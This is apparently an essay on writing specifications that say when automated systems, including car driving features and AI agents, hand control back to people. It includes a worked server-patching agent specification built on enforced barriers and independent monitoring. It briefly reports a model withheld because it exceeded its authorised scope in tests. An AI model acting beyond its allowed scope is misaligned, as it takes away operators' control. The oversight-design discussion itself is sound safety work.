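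Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest of the three cases, since the model already had a scope and sometimes exceeded it. Withholding the model therefore makes more sense than rewriting the scope.

The remedy for the second and third kinds of failure is a barrier that puts the forbidden action out of the agent's reach. An agent without a password for the customer database or a network route to it can't touch the database by ordinary means, even if it misreads or ignores an instruction to leave it alone. Software that refuses to engage on unsuitable roads is likewise a barrier, while Tesla's written warning about those roads was only an instruction. Barriers can also have gaps, as the Hugging Face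 incident showed, so the specification needs both the instruction and the barrier, along with monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent's own reports. Zhu and Cai would widen an agent's scope only where there is evidence that its authority is bounded, its failures are detected and recovery is safe.

### A patching agent on one page

An online shop has 400 identical web servers and wants an agent to install security updates between 01:00 and 05:00. The agent works on a batch of 20 servers at a time. It takes each server out of traffic, saves a snapshot (a copy of its disk), installs the updates, restarts the server, runs a health check and returns it to traffic. Updating a batch takes eight minutes, and restoring its snapshots takes ten. These figures and those in the specification are invented.

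| Part | Requirement | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | By 05:00, every server on tonight's list has the approved updates and passes its health check, or appears on a list of exceptions with the reason | A scanner that the agent can't alter |
| Permitted | The six steps above, plus restoring a snapshot, with at most 20 servers out of traffic at any time | A gateway that accepts only these seven commands |
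| Forbidden | Reaching databases or outside addresses; changing permissions or monitoring; starting other agents | No credentials, no network route |
| Completion | Stop when the scanner has accounted for every server | The scanner, which closes the gateway |
| Last start | Begin no batch after 04:25 | The gateway's clock |
| Data | The server list is under 24 hours old, and every update has a valid signature | The gateway |
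| Monitoring | Health data and the log of commands are at most 60 seconds old | A separate program that can pause the gateway |
| Version | Model, tools and instructions are the ones the company tested | A check at start-up |
| Operator | A named engineer is on duty from 00:45, answers within 15 minutes and supervises at most one other agent | Sign-in at 00:45, without which the run doesn't start |
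| Changes | Only that engineer may change the server list or the updates | Signed tickets |

The agent starts no new batch while it waits for an answer, and unfinished servers stay out of traffic.

| Trigger | The agent stops and asks when | After 15 minutes without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The server list and the servers disagree about the installed version on more than 8 servers | End the run |
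| Novelty | An update has been on the ten test servers for less than 24 hours | Leave that update out |
| Novelty | An error that isn't on the list of known errors appears on a second server | End the run |
| Stakes | Nobody could undo an update within 10 minutes | Leave that update out |
| Drift | Three servers in one batch, or nine in one night, fail their health check | End the run |
| Drift | The agent has sent more than 10 commands to one server | End the run |
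| Lost monitoring | Health data or the log is more than 60 seconds old | End the run |

The specification needs to define "end the run" because this determines the state the shop will be in when its staff arrive. When the run ends, the gateway stops accepting the agent's commands. A separate program restores every unfinished server from its snapshot and returns it to traffic only if it passes its health check. Servers that the agent has already patched successfully stay patched. The agent's credentials expire, and a ticket lists every server that still needs updates. No server is left half-patched, and at least 380 of the 400 are serving customers. Restoring a snapshot discards anything written to the disk since it was taken. This is harmless on servers that store no orders, but it would erase recent orders from a database, which is one reason databases are out of scope.

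Working backwards gives the latest time a batch can start, just as it gave the car's handback point. A batch that fails at the end of patching needs 33 minutes: 8 to patch, 15 to wait for the engineer and 10 to restore. If it starts at 04:25, everything is stable by 04:58. An undisturbed run starts its twentieth and last batch at 03:32, which leaves 53 minutes to spare, enough for three questions that each take the engineer the full 15 minutes. The agent already has the list of updates, so it can ask its questions about them at 00:45, just as the car can announce a motorway exit well ahead. The 15 minutes are a placeholder until the company has timed how long its engineers take to answer at three in the morning.

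The limits on failed health checks have to distinguish a bad update from unrelated failures. Suppose 1% of servers fail for unrelated reasons. The chance of three or more failures in a batch of 20 is then about 0.1%, or 2% over a night's 20 batches. The chance of nine or more among all 400 servers is also about 2%, so the two limits together would interrupt a healthy run roughly one night in 25. Lowering the batch limit to two would cause false alarms on almost 30% of nights, and the engineer would soon start ignoring them. With the limit at three, an update that breaks 30% of servers would still have a 96% chance of being caught in the first batch. An update that breaks only 5% would often stay below the batch limit for several batches, but it would reach the overall limit of nine after about 180 servers. These calculations assume that servers fail independently, which isn't true if a network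 cable fails.

The limit of ten commands catches an agent that keeps trying. A successful patch takes six commands, and a failed one takes eight, because the agent has to restore the snapshot, repeat the health check and return the server to traffic. An agent that has sent eleven is doing something the author didn't foresee, even if every command is permitted.

If the engineer had to approve every command instead, they would get 2,400 requests on a normal night. At 15 seconds each, the approvals would take ten hours, but the window is four hours long.

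Ending the run also leaves the remaining servers with a known weakness for another day. The shop can accept that for a routine update, but if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the specification needs a different last column. The agent might ring a second engineer after five minutes. If neither engineer answers, it has to either continue with an update that may be breaking servers or take the unpatched ones offline and close much of the shop. The shop's owner should make that choice beforehand, because the agent will need the answer while everyone is asleep.

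## How often the handback point is left out, and why

The patching agent's specification has seven triggers for stopping to ask. Engineers and critics of automation often complain that real specifications have none, so operators learn where the handback point is only when they reach it. The complaint is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many specifications leave it out. Companies rarely publish their specifications, so a fair sample is hard to assemble. Mavridou and colleagues came closest by counting published requirements, but their sources weren't representative.

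Without a count, the best evidence comes from the rules that tell developers what to specify, and from what developers disclose about their products.

### Eight documents compared

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomy in weapons. The EU's AI Act will impose duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 13 covers the instructions supplied with the system, and Article 14 covers human oversight. The table compares these with the vehicle documents, drafts of the IMO's code for autonomous ships, the medical standard IEC 60601-1-10 and Singapore's governance framework for AI agents.

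| Document | Task | Conditions | Operator | Handback point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Defines the driving task | Defines the ODD as a concept | A role for each level | A request at Level 3, "several seconds" ahead |
| UN Regulation 157 | Lane keeping on motorways | Limits declared by the manufacturer | Available to take over | Triggers, deadlines and a minimum wait |
| UN Regulation 185 | The driving task, for each feature | An ODD for each feature | A fallback user or none | A handback procedure whose start is unclear |
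| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Intended purpose | Foreseeable circumstances that create risks | Able to understand, override and stop the system | None that the system must start |
| Directive 3000.09 | Attacks that match the commander's intentions | Time frame, area and other limits | Trained, and able to exercise judgement over the use of force | End the attack or get operator input when it can't stay within the limits |
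| IMO code (drafts) | The ship's concept of operations | An operational envelope | The master and crew, on board or ashore | A fallback when the ship can't stay in its envelope; timing left to the design |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | The bodily measurement to control | Intended patients and use | Instructions and alarms for the user | A fallback mode; the manufacturer sets the trigger |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on tools and permissions | Limits on data and access | Named people who approve and answer for actions | Types of occasion; the company sets the thresholds |

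Of the eight documents, only Regulation 157 sets deadlines that a tester could time, and it also covers the narrowest task. Most of the others identify the circumstances for handing back control but leave someone else to set the warning time. A rule covering many products can reasonably omit that figure, because no single warning time suits both a harbour ferry and an oil tanker, but it can still require the developer to choose one and justify it. The documents were picked for their influence, so they can't show how often individual specifications fail, but they suggest that handback points are more often too vague to test than missing altogether.

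The weapons directive requires a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended to end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. Like the NASA requirement for robots, this lets the designer choose between acting and asking. But here the commander supplies the time and area, so a tester can check them, and under either option the weapon stops attacking until somebody has decided.

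The AI Act comes closest to a real omission. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can notice anomalies, disregard its output and halt it with a stop button or similar. All of these depend on a person noticing that something is wrong, which the monitoring experiments showed people to be bad at. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding by itself, mentions mechanisms to help people decide "if, when and how to intervene". In the articles themselves, the closest thing to a fixed handback point is the rule that two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification before anybody acts on it. A provider could argue that oversight "commensurate with the risks" already implies a duty to make the system alert a person when it needs intervention, but a provider that prefers not to build this could argue that it doesn't.

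### What thirty AI agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what developers make public about their AI agents. It records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, drawn from public documents and correspondence with the developers rather than from experiments on the agents.

| What the documentation shows | Agents (of 30) |
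|---|---|
| The user can pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No stop option, although the agent runs by itself | 4 |
| Command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations, such as editing files | 3 |
| Browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps, such as payments | 4 |
| A "watch mode" for following critical actions live | 5 |
| No easy way to step in during a run | 5 |

The rows overlap and don't add up to 30. Those on approval describe the simplest type of handback point, a reserved decision. The paper gives no figure for agents that stop because they have reached a limit of their own, such as contradictory data or a task they can't do. It therefore provides more information about the user's power to interrupt than about the agent's duty to ask. Even that power can be crude, since on some business platforms the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

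A feature may exist even if it isn't documented, so Staufer and colleagues mark "none found" separately from "none". They also gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but 23% replied, and the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 had no public information. The share was highest for business agents (66%) and lowest for chat agents (44%). A buyer may have to use one of these agents to find out when it will ask for help.

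### The question the UN drafters put off

The drafting of UN Regulation 185 shows how part of a handback can remain undefined. For example, in April the drafters recommended leaving the explanation of fallback out of the guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they preferred to wait until the next phase of work rather than speculate about how features with a fallback user differ from those without one.

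Work on other parts of the handback also had to wait. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the working group's list of future topics in May included remote assistance, which the original texts did not address, and deactivation (the procedure by which the system gives up control), which needed amendment. A later version, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*, lists both under amendment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another paper counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft regulation, but the regulation defined only remote termination, which means switching a feature off from a distance until somebody lifts the ban. This is the only remote function on the British drafters' list that does not give a remote person anything to watch, answer or steer.

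The UN's vehicle forum approved the regulation in June with these questions open. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in late September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a deactivation started by the system begins. They proposed that an advance notice to the user should not count as the start. This matters for the motorway feature, which announces an exit a minute ahead and makes its formal request later. If the announcement started the ten-second countdown, the car would begin to stop while an attentive driver was still reading. They also warned that another clause could seem to require the system to begin handing over whenever a user asks, even if that user is unfit to drive.

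The drafters may have left the details to manufacturers on purpose. The mandate for the second phase calls for rules that are performance-based and technology-neutral, and a manufacturer still has to defend its choices in a safety case. That would explain why the text gives no universal figure in seconds, but not why it doesn't define when counting starts. The mandate also requires decisions by consensus, and it is easier to agree to delete a disputed sentence than to replace it. I think the drafters were right to leave details out rather than guess, since approval authorities in many countries will rely on the guidance. But manufacturers will be designing cars in the meantime. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the second phase should bring at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028.

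### The trouble with levels

"Level 3" settles only who must respond to a handback, but an author who writes it may feel that it settles the handback itself. Military engineers used similar scales until the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the Pentagon to abandon them. The board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them of little use for design because they concentrated on the computer and neglected its collaboration with the operator. The studies also implied that a vehicle could work at one level for an entire mission. In practice, a drone might work at two levels at once, following its route without supervision while a person decides where to point the camera.

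The board's alternative to levels would make it harder to leave out the moment of handback, although the board did not specifically complain about that omission. Designers would assign each function to the computer or the person, separately for each phase of the mission. If the computer navigates while the drone is cruising and the pilot navigates while it is landing, somebody has to specify what ends the cruise. The board also found that designers often made such assignments implicitly. Handbacks usually happen when a mission departs from its plan, but the board found that most work on autonomy had gone into the parts that proceed as planned, such as following a route.

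Autonomy levels for AI agents have the same weakness. Staufer and colleagues use a scale from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only observes. They place ChatGPT Agent from 2 to 4, depending on what it is doing. A user who moves from asking a question to ordering a purchase may not realise that the agent has begun to act in the real world. The range "2 to 4" doesn't identify the step at which the agent will ask the user.

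Still, levels can't be the main cause of the omission. Regulation 157 covers what the industry calls a Level 3 feature, and it has the most detailed handback requirements in the comparison. The AI Act doesn't use levels, and it doesn't require a handback request either. A level is a useful label if the author also writes the rest of the specification.

### A sum with no owner

The distance needed for a handback depends on the work of several teams. For the motorway feature, one team builds the sensors, another designs the warning and a third sets the braking. Suppose the sensor team assumes that drivers respond within 5 seconds. At 110 km/h, with a second for detection and braking at 4 m/s², it calculates that the car must recognise a limit 300 m ahead:

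30.6 × (1 + 5) + 30.6²/8 ≈ 300 m

The team designing the warning gives drivers 10 seconds to respond, as Regulation 157 requires, and the car needs 453 m for this. Each team can meet its own specification and pass its own tests, but a car whose driver doesn't respond will stop about 150 m beyond the limit.

The split is worse when it runs between companies. HubSpot, a business software company, supplies templates that customers use to build their own agents. According to Staufer and colleagues, these agents require approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use, while its customers have no way to inspect the model's behaviour. The AI Act allows a similar division, since the provider may build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the customer to carry out. In October 2026,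 Britain considered what would happen if suppliers could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. The problems listed in its paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, included difficulty in splitting the requirements, withheld information and unclear legal responsibility.

Divided ownership doesn't explain every case. Perplexity supplies both the Comet browser and the agent in it, yet Staufer and colleagues found that the agent proceeds without approvals once a user has started it. OpenAI, which controls the model and the software around it, has ChatGPT Agent ask the user before a checkout. A single owner can specify a handback point more easily, but still has to decide to include one. A company with several teams can at least make one named engineer responsible for the whole calculation and require each team to report any change to its part.

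### Limits that nobody knows

An author can't place a handback point just before a system fails without knowing where it fails, and test drives may not show this. If a driving feature makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 km, a million kilometres of test driving will produce about ten mistakes. If these are spread over rain, low sun, tunnels and roadworks, two or three will happen in rain, which is too few to show whether the trouble starts at 2 mm or 6 mm of rain an hour.

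The handback point is harder to specify for some new designs, such as end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Japan's paper for the UN group, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, says such systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but raises concerns about how well people can understand their decisions, reproduce their behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. The motorway feature requests a takeover when its camera data conflicts with its map about which lane is open. An end-to-end system without a detailed map can't make that comparison, so its engineers would need another trigger, perhaps an independent program that checks the planned path for obstacles.

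This explanation accounts well for missing low-confidence triggers but much less well for the others, because nobody needs failure data to know that the motorway ends in 2 km, that a payment is irreversible or that the driver has unbuckled. When a limit is uncertain, the author can choose a cautious one and relax it as evidence comes in. For example, the feature could stop operating at 2 mm of rain an hour until the company has driven enough in heavier rain. The real objection may be that a cautious limit makes the product less useful at first.

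### Sales and liability

A brochure that promises a relaxing drive is less appealing if it also lists when the driver must stop watching a film and take over. S&P Global's account of customers who paid thousands of euros for features that regularly switched off suggests that handbacks hurt sales. The figures on AI agents also fit this explanation. Staufer and colleagues found published capability benchmarks for nine of the 30 agents they studied, while 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. They call this selective disclosure a weaker form of "safety-washing".

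But a specification may include the handback point even if the manufacturer doesn't publish it. Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to list takeover situations, but the list goes to the approval authority rather than the public. A company that publishes no safety results may have none, and the evidence for deliberate concealment is circumstantial.

Liability can encourage a company to specify a handback point or discourage it from doing so. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a user who has received a valid request to take over loses the special protection from driving offences once the time allowed for the transition runs out. A clear handback point can therefore move responsibility from the company to the user, which gives the company a reason to specify one and to set it early. But a precise clause such as "the feature shall request a takeover at least 422 m before the limit" gives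 an injured person's lawyer something definite to check against the car's log. A vague clause such as "the driver must be ready to take over at any time" gives the company most of the benefit with little of the risk. Fear of liability probably leads companies to write vague clauses more often than to write nothing about handback.

### Scores for finishing

A benchmark for AI agents typically gives one point for a completed task and none for anything else. An agent therefore scores higher on average by trying than by stopping to ask, even if its chance of success is only 1%.

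Suppose instead that a botched attempt costs c points and asking still scores zero. Trying now pays only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 4, the agent should ask unless its chance of success exceeds 80%. Kalai and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, made the same argument about language models that guess instead of admitting ignorance. They found that almost all of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

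For years, California required companies that tested self-driving cars to report how often the system disengaged or the safety driver took over. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, so a handback counted against a company even if it prevented a crash. A company could improve its rank by making the car better, choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to intervene less.

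It is less certain how strongly these scores influence products. Anthropic's coding agent stopped to ask more often than its users interrupted it, even though coding benchmarks also reward finished work. Customers may reject an agent that goes ahead with the wrong task, which gives developers a reason to make it ask. Scores for finishing seem most likely to matter where a specification omits the handback point, because engineers then have a score to improve and no requirement limiting how they improve it.

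Unknown limits and divided ownership seem to me the strongest of these explanations, because they would produce gaps even in a company that had nothing to hide and didn't care about rankings. They also fit Regulation 157, which covers one narrow task and makes a single manufacturer responsible for the whole handover.

### When there is nothing to hand back to

Leaving out the handback point can also be sensible. A driverless taxi may carry a child or somebody who has never learned to drive. An insulin pump has to keep working while its wearer is asleep, and a Mars rover's operators may be 20 minutes away by radio. If such a system stops to wait for a person, it may make a manageable problem dangerous.

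In these cases, the specification can say "none" and name the fallback: "No occupant shall have to drive. At any limit, the taxi shall reach a mitigated risk condition without help." This is stronger than leaving the line blank because it can be proved wrong. If the taxi waits at a broken traffic light until a control room tells it to proceed, it does have a handback point, and the specification needs to state the control room's duties and response time. Britain's October paper for the UN group, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also suggests considering requirements for what a system does when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

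"None" may also apply only part of the time. The pump's entry could read, "While the wearer is asleep, the pump shall not depend on an answer to any alarm." During the day, the pump may prompt the wearer to do a finger-prick test.

Another defence of leaving out the handback point is that a fixed point can work worse than judgement. The landing software followed its rule that every 11-inch object was an obstacle, and so rejected good sites full of tumbleweed. A capable AI agent might recognise an unusual request that no list of triggers covers, and might also see that a request is harmless even though it matches a trigger. Fixing the point in advance could make such an agent both more annoying and less safe.

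If the author trusts the system to judge when to ask, the specification can state the rule it should use. For the agent that answers a research-group leader's email, suppose a question takes two minutes of the leader's time and a wrong reply takes an hour to put right. If q is the agent's chance of getting the reply wrong, sending it without asking leads to an average of 60q minutes of repair. The agent should ask when 60q > 2, or when q exceeds about 3.3%. The decision depends on q for each email, and the leader can change the threshold by changing either time.

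The rule works only if the agent's estimate of q is roughly right. Before relying on it, the group could have the agent draft replies to several hundred old emails and the leader could mark the bad ones. If 10% of the replies that the agent gave a 2% chance of being wrong are bad, the agent will ask too seldom, and the group needs fixed triggers until the estimate improves. The rule also assumes that somebody can repair a mistake in an hour. Nobody can recall an unpublished result from a journalist's inbox, so the agent should always ask before sending one.

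## Checking the specification and testing the handback

A specification can contain all four parts and still describe a car that stops beyond its limit. A careful reader can find many such faults before anybody builds the car, but finding the rest requires testing. Someone other than the author should check the specification, because the author remembers what each vague phrase was meant to say and may not notice that it is vague.

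### A review in five steps

Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021), in *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, give developers of Level 3 and Level 4 features 155 questions to work through. Most of the group worked for carmakers or their suppliers. The questions come from L3Pilot, a European research project supported by EUCAR, the car industry's research council, in which more than 750 people tried 70 vehicles. L3Pilot (2021) published a longer version under the same title.

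Only some of the questions concern the handback. They fit into a review in five steps:

| Step | What the reviewer looks for | Related question in the code, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Each part present | A task, conditions, operator's duties and a handback point, or "none" with a named fallback | Does a specification of the function exist, including its ODD? |
| Each limit measurable | A number, a unit and a way to measure it | Can anybody measure the function's limits? |
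| Each trigger detectable | A named sensor or data source, and a warning time | Can the function detect each limit of its ODD? |
| Each duty evidenced | Trials with ordinary users and a check on the road | Do drivers respond when they have to retake control? |
| Each silence answered | What the system does when a wait runs out | Does the car stop safely if the driver doesn't react? |

Checking in this order saves work. Nobody can test whether a car detects a limit until the specification gives that limit a number, and drivers' response times don't matter if the car never issues a takeover request.

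The code's question on detection needs tightening, because it covers only whether the function can detect a limit "once it is reached". The accompanying explanation calls for the car to recognise a boundary before leaving the ODD, which is what a handback needs. Cao and colleagues accept that a Level 3 feature's stopping strategy could be very simple, but recommend defining what the car does if the driver doesn't take over. They distinguish three cases: the car has issued no request, the driver has noticed a request, or the driver has missed one. The driver may react or not in each case, so the reviewer can ask for a result for all six combinations. Specification writers may easily forget the case where the driver grabs the wheel in alarm without a request from the car.

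The code allows a "no" to any question if the developer records the reason, which suits a document written for many products. In a review of one specification, a "no" at any of the five steps should count as a fault until the author justifies it.

### Three faults visible on paper

Suppose the motorway feature's specification says, "The feature shall request a takeover when the crosswind exceeds 60 km/h." The limit has a number and a unit, but the car has no wind gauge. To find faults like this, the reviewer can draw a table with a row for each trigger and a column for each sensor or data source, then mark which sources can detect each trigger. A row without a mark is a trigger the car can't detect. The author can add a source, such as a roadside weather station, or use a stand-in, such as the steering correction needed to stay in lane. The stand-in needs its own test, since a sloping road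 surface also calls for correction.

A specification can allow people less time than they need to take over. If a car travelling at 110 km/h announces a lane closure 200 m ahead, the driver has 6.5 seconds, although the operator's duties allow ten. Later edits can introduce the same fault. If the last start in the server-patching specification is moved from 04:25 to 04:40, a failed batch, which takes 33 minutes to sort out, would run until 05:13, after the window has closed.

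Two parts of the specification can also contradict each other even if each is sensible by itself. For example, some motorways open the hard shoulder to traffic at rush hour. If the operating conditions include those roads and the fallback requires the car to stop on the shoulder, out of traffic, the car has no permitted place to stop at rush hour. The reviewer can look for contradictions by comparing the parts in pairs. With the fallback counted separately, the specification has five parts and therefore ten pairs, which the reviewer can compare in an afternoon.

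Published rules have similar faults. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out to the UN drafters in September 2026 that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A reviewer should therefore check that each requirement has a test to show whether the finished car meets it, and that each test has a requirement that explains what a failure means.

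### Running the tests

A review can't establish whether the camera really sees 150 m or whether drivers really answer within ten seconds. For the motorway feature, the tests might look like this:

| Test | Example | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary scenario | Approach a mapped limit at 60, 90 and 110 km/h | The car issues the request at least 201, 328 and 422 m ahead |
| Injected fault | Cut off the radar data six seconds into the wait | The car still stops before the limit |
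| Untrained user | Issue a request to somebody an hour into a film | The user takes over within ten seconds and stays in lane for the next 30 |
| No response | The person in the driver's seat keeps their eyes shut | The car stops before the limit, in the best place the specification allows, and calls the control room |

The boundary distances come from the handback requirement's formula, 10v + v²/8. Testers should also keep the car near a limit, for instance with rain that makes the sensor reading fluctuate around its action value of 2.1 mm/h. The car fails if it requests a takeover, withdraws the request and then issues it again. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft UN guidance lets an assessor test inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it, and run some of the tests in simulation. Databases of recorded driving can supply scenarios, but Cao and colleagues warn that these databases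 may lack rare events, which experts then have to add.

Engineers can inject faults thousands of times in simulation, first with the feature's software alone and then with the real control unit connected to a simulated road. They should try each fault during normal driving, during the wait and during the fallback manoeuvre. Besides cutting off the radar, they should freeze its last reading or delay its data by half a second. Cao and colleagues point out that the car is likely to be missing some of its usual information when it needs its stopping manoeuvre. They ask developers to compare what the sensors still supply at that moment with what the manoeuvre requires.

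The company needs to define a successful takeover before user trials begin, or it may be tempted to reclassify awkward results. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have proposed that a "suitably engaged" user must be in a position to operate the controls and must have responded appropriately to the handover. The user could be looking at any of several areas that matter for driving. A specification could adopt that definition now.

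Tests in which the operator does not respond should cover every handback trigger, because different software may handle different triggers. The online shop can run such a test by switching off the engineer's phone, causing an unknown error on two test servers and checking that the run ends after 15 minutes.

An outside assessor may find a failure that the manufacturer cannot reproduce. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance proposed in July has the manufacturer repeat the assessor's tests. If the results agree, the manufacturer develops a remedy, and if they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy. A single repeat proves little about an occasional failure, because a car that fails one run in 20 will pass that repeat 95% of the time. The test plan should therefore require many repeats and fix their number in advance.

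### Missed and needless requests

A request counts as missed if the car has not issued it by the handback point, even if it issues it later. A request is needless if the car issues it for a condition that does not exist. A car that asks all the time can pass a test that counts only missed requests, so the specification needs separate limits on missed and needless requests.

In fog, the feature estimates how far away it can detect a stationary car. Suppose the estimate is right on average but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 m. In thick fog the true distance is 140 m, so the feature must request a takeover. In haze it is 175 m, and a request would be unnecessary. Over a year, a fleet meets 1,000 stretches of thick fog and 50,000 of haze. All these figures are invented.

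| Request when the estimate falls below | Missed in thick fog | Needless in haze | Missed per year | Needless per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 15.9% | 0.6% | 159 | 310 |
| 155 m | 6.7% | 2.3% | 67 | 1,140 |
| 160 m | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23 | 3,340 |
| 165 m | 0.6% | 15.9% | 6 | 7,930 |
| 170 m | 0.1% | 30.9% | 1 | 15,430 |

Raising the threshold from 150 m to 165 m removes almost all the missed requests, but then only one request in nine is genuine, and drivers might start ignoring the genuine ones too.

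Suppose the specification allows at most 1% missed requests in thick fog and 5% needless ones in haze. The first ceiling requires a threshold of at least 163 m, and the second a threshold of at most 159 m. No threshold meets both, so further adjustment won't help. The engineers need a more accurate estimate, with a standard deviation of at most 8.8 m. If nobody can achieve that, the author has to decide which ceiling to relax. The author can probably relax the ceiling on missed requests in fog, because the car also slows down to stay within its detection distance, but should not do so for a limit without such a second protection.

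### How many trials are enough

If a takeover fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. To claim a failure rate below 1%, a company therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 470 trials. With two failures it needs about 630. The company has to choose the number of trials beforehand. If it keeps adding trials after each failure until the bound falls below 1%, it will pass too many bad systems.

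A system that meets the requirement can also fail this test. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is only 22%. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Engineers should therefore aim for a failure rate well below the one they intend to claim, or plan a larger trial that tolerates a few failures.

The motorway feature would be unlikely to pass. With the takeover times assumed earlier, 5.5% of drivers need more than ten seconds, so 300 trials would produce about 16 failures. The feature would have to wait more than 14 seconds to bring the rate below 1%. Alternatively, the author can accept a higher rate of unanswered requests and rely on the fallback, but would then need stronger evidence that the fallback works.

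The trials also have to be independent. Sixty people doing five takeovers each provide fewer than 300 independent trials, because someone who is slow once is likely to be slow again. If each person does m of the n takeovers, and the correlation between takeovers by the same person is ρ, the data are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 takeovers are equivalent to 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 3%. An average can also hide a high failure rate in one group. If 30 of 300 participants are over 70 and none of them fails, the bound for drivers of that age is still about 10%.

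### What volunteers may not show

More trials narrow the bound, but they can't correct for participants who behave differently from customers. People who volunteer to test an automated car may be unusually interested in the technology. They usually arrive rested, receive a careful explanation and know they are being watched. Customers may be driving home from a night shift, and after a year with the car they may trust the feature too much or have lost some of their driving skill. Cao and colleagues ask manufacturers to check for both problems after sales begin.

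The error can also go the other way. Some participants may respond more slowly in a simulator than on a real motorway because they know they can't get hurt. The company could hide the purpose of the trial, include long, uneventful drives and invite the same people back after months of use. Each trial would cost more, but 300 realistic takeovers are more useful than 3,000 by colleagues from the engineering department.

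### The UN debate over "sufficient" tests

The draft guidance to Regulation 185 has to explain what counts as "sufficient" testing of the fallback response. In a proposal of 30 April 2026, the European Commission simplified the definition to refer to the scope of the tests. Manufacturers are encouraged to justify their choice of scenarios and the overall number. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the revision removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for calculating sample size.

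A companion proposal of the same day says that test users should reflect the people reasonably expected to use the system and should not be limited to engineers. It still encourages manufacturers to provide calculations to explain how many participants they used, along with the assumptions behind that number. But the guidance creates no new obligations, so a manufacturer could probably leave the calculations out.

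There is a case for the removal, because testing a fallback in which the car stops by itself doesn't require a sample of users, and a shuttle on one fixed route needs fewer scenarios than a car that drives on every motorway in Europe. The case is weaker for the number of runs. A manufacturer that reports 20 successful stops in each scenario can call this sufficient, although the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in any one scenario would be about 14%. An approval authority needs to calculate this bound to judge such a claim, whether or not the guidance mentions it.

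The drafters also gave up on explaining how to analyse the criticality of tests. Their testing group considered several options but couldn't agree on one, so it proposed deleting the passage, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The guidance is not yet final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reproduces the September decision to send it to the UN's vehicle forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists a version dated 13 November for the first meeting. In the meantime, manufacturers can take questions to a new UN workshop on implementing the regulation.

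### Monitoring in service

A fleet gathers evidence much faster than a laboratory. If 10,000 cars each issue one takeover request a day, they produce 300 takeovers in under an hour, by real customers who aren't expecting the request. Those customers also bear the risk, so it makes sense to start small. The first 100 cars would take three days to reach 300 takeovers, and the company could review the results before selling more cars.

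For each request, the log should record the cause, the distance to the limit, the driver's response, any fallback and where the car stopped. The car's runtime monitoring uses some of the same data to decide what to do at that moment, and the company uses the logs to check whether the specification's assumptions hold.

Crashes are too rare to show this quickly, so companies also look for warning signs. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs reports tests of two of them on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Most alarms from such an indicator would still be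 false, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing. An engineer could use the indicator to choose which logs to read, but would still need to read them.

### California's new reports

California's new rules replace disengagement reports, which journalists used to rank test fleets, with reports of system failures relevant to the driving task. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines such a failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably performing its part of the driving. Companies report a failure only when a test driver takes over because of it.

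The old reports covered every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The department concluded that those reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that the new ones would reflect performance rather than cautious operating practice. Commenters on the draft rules had also argued that reporting routine deactivations could be burdensome.

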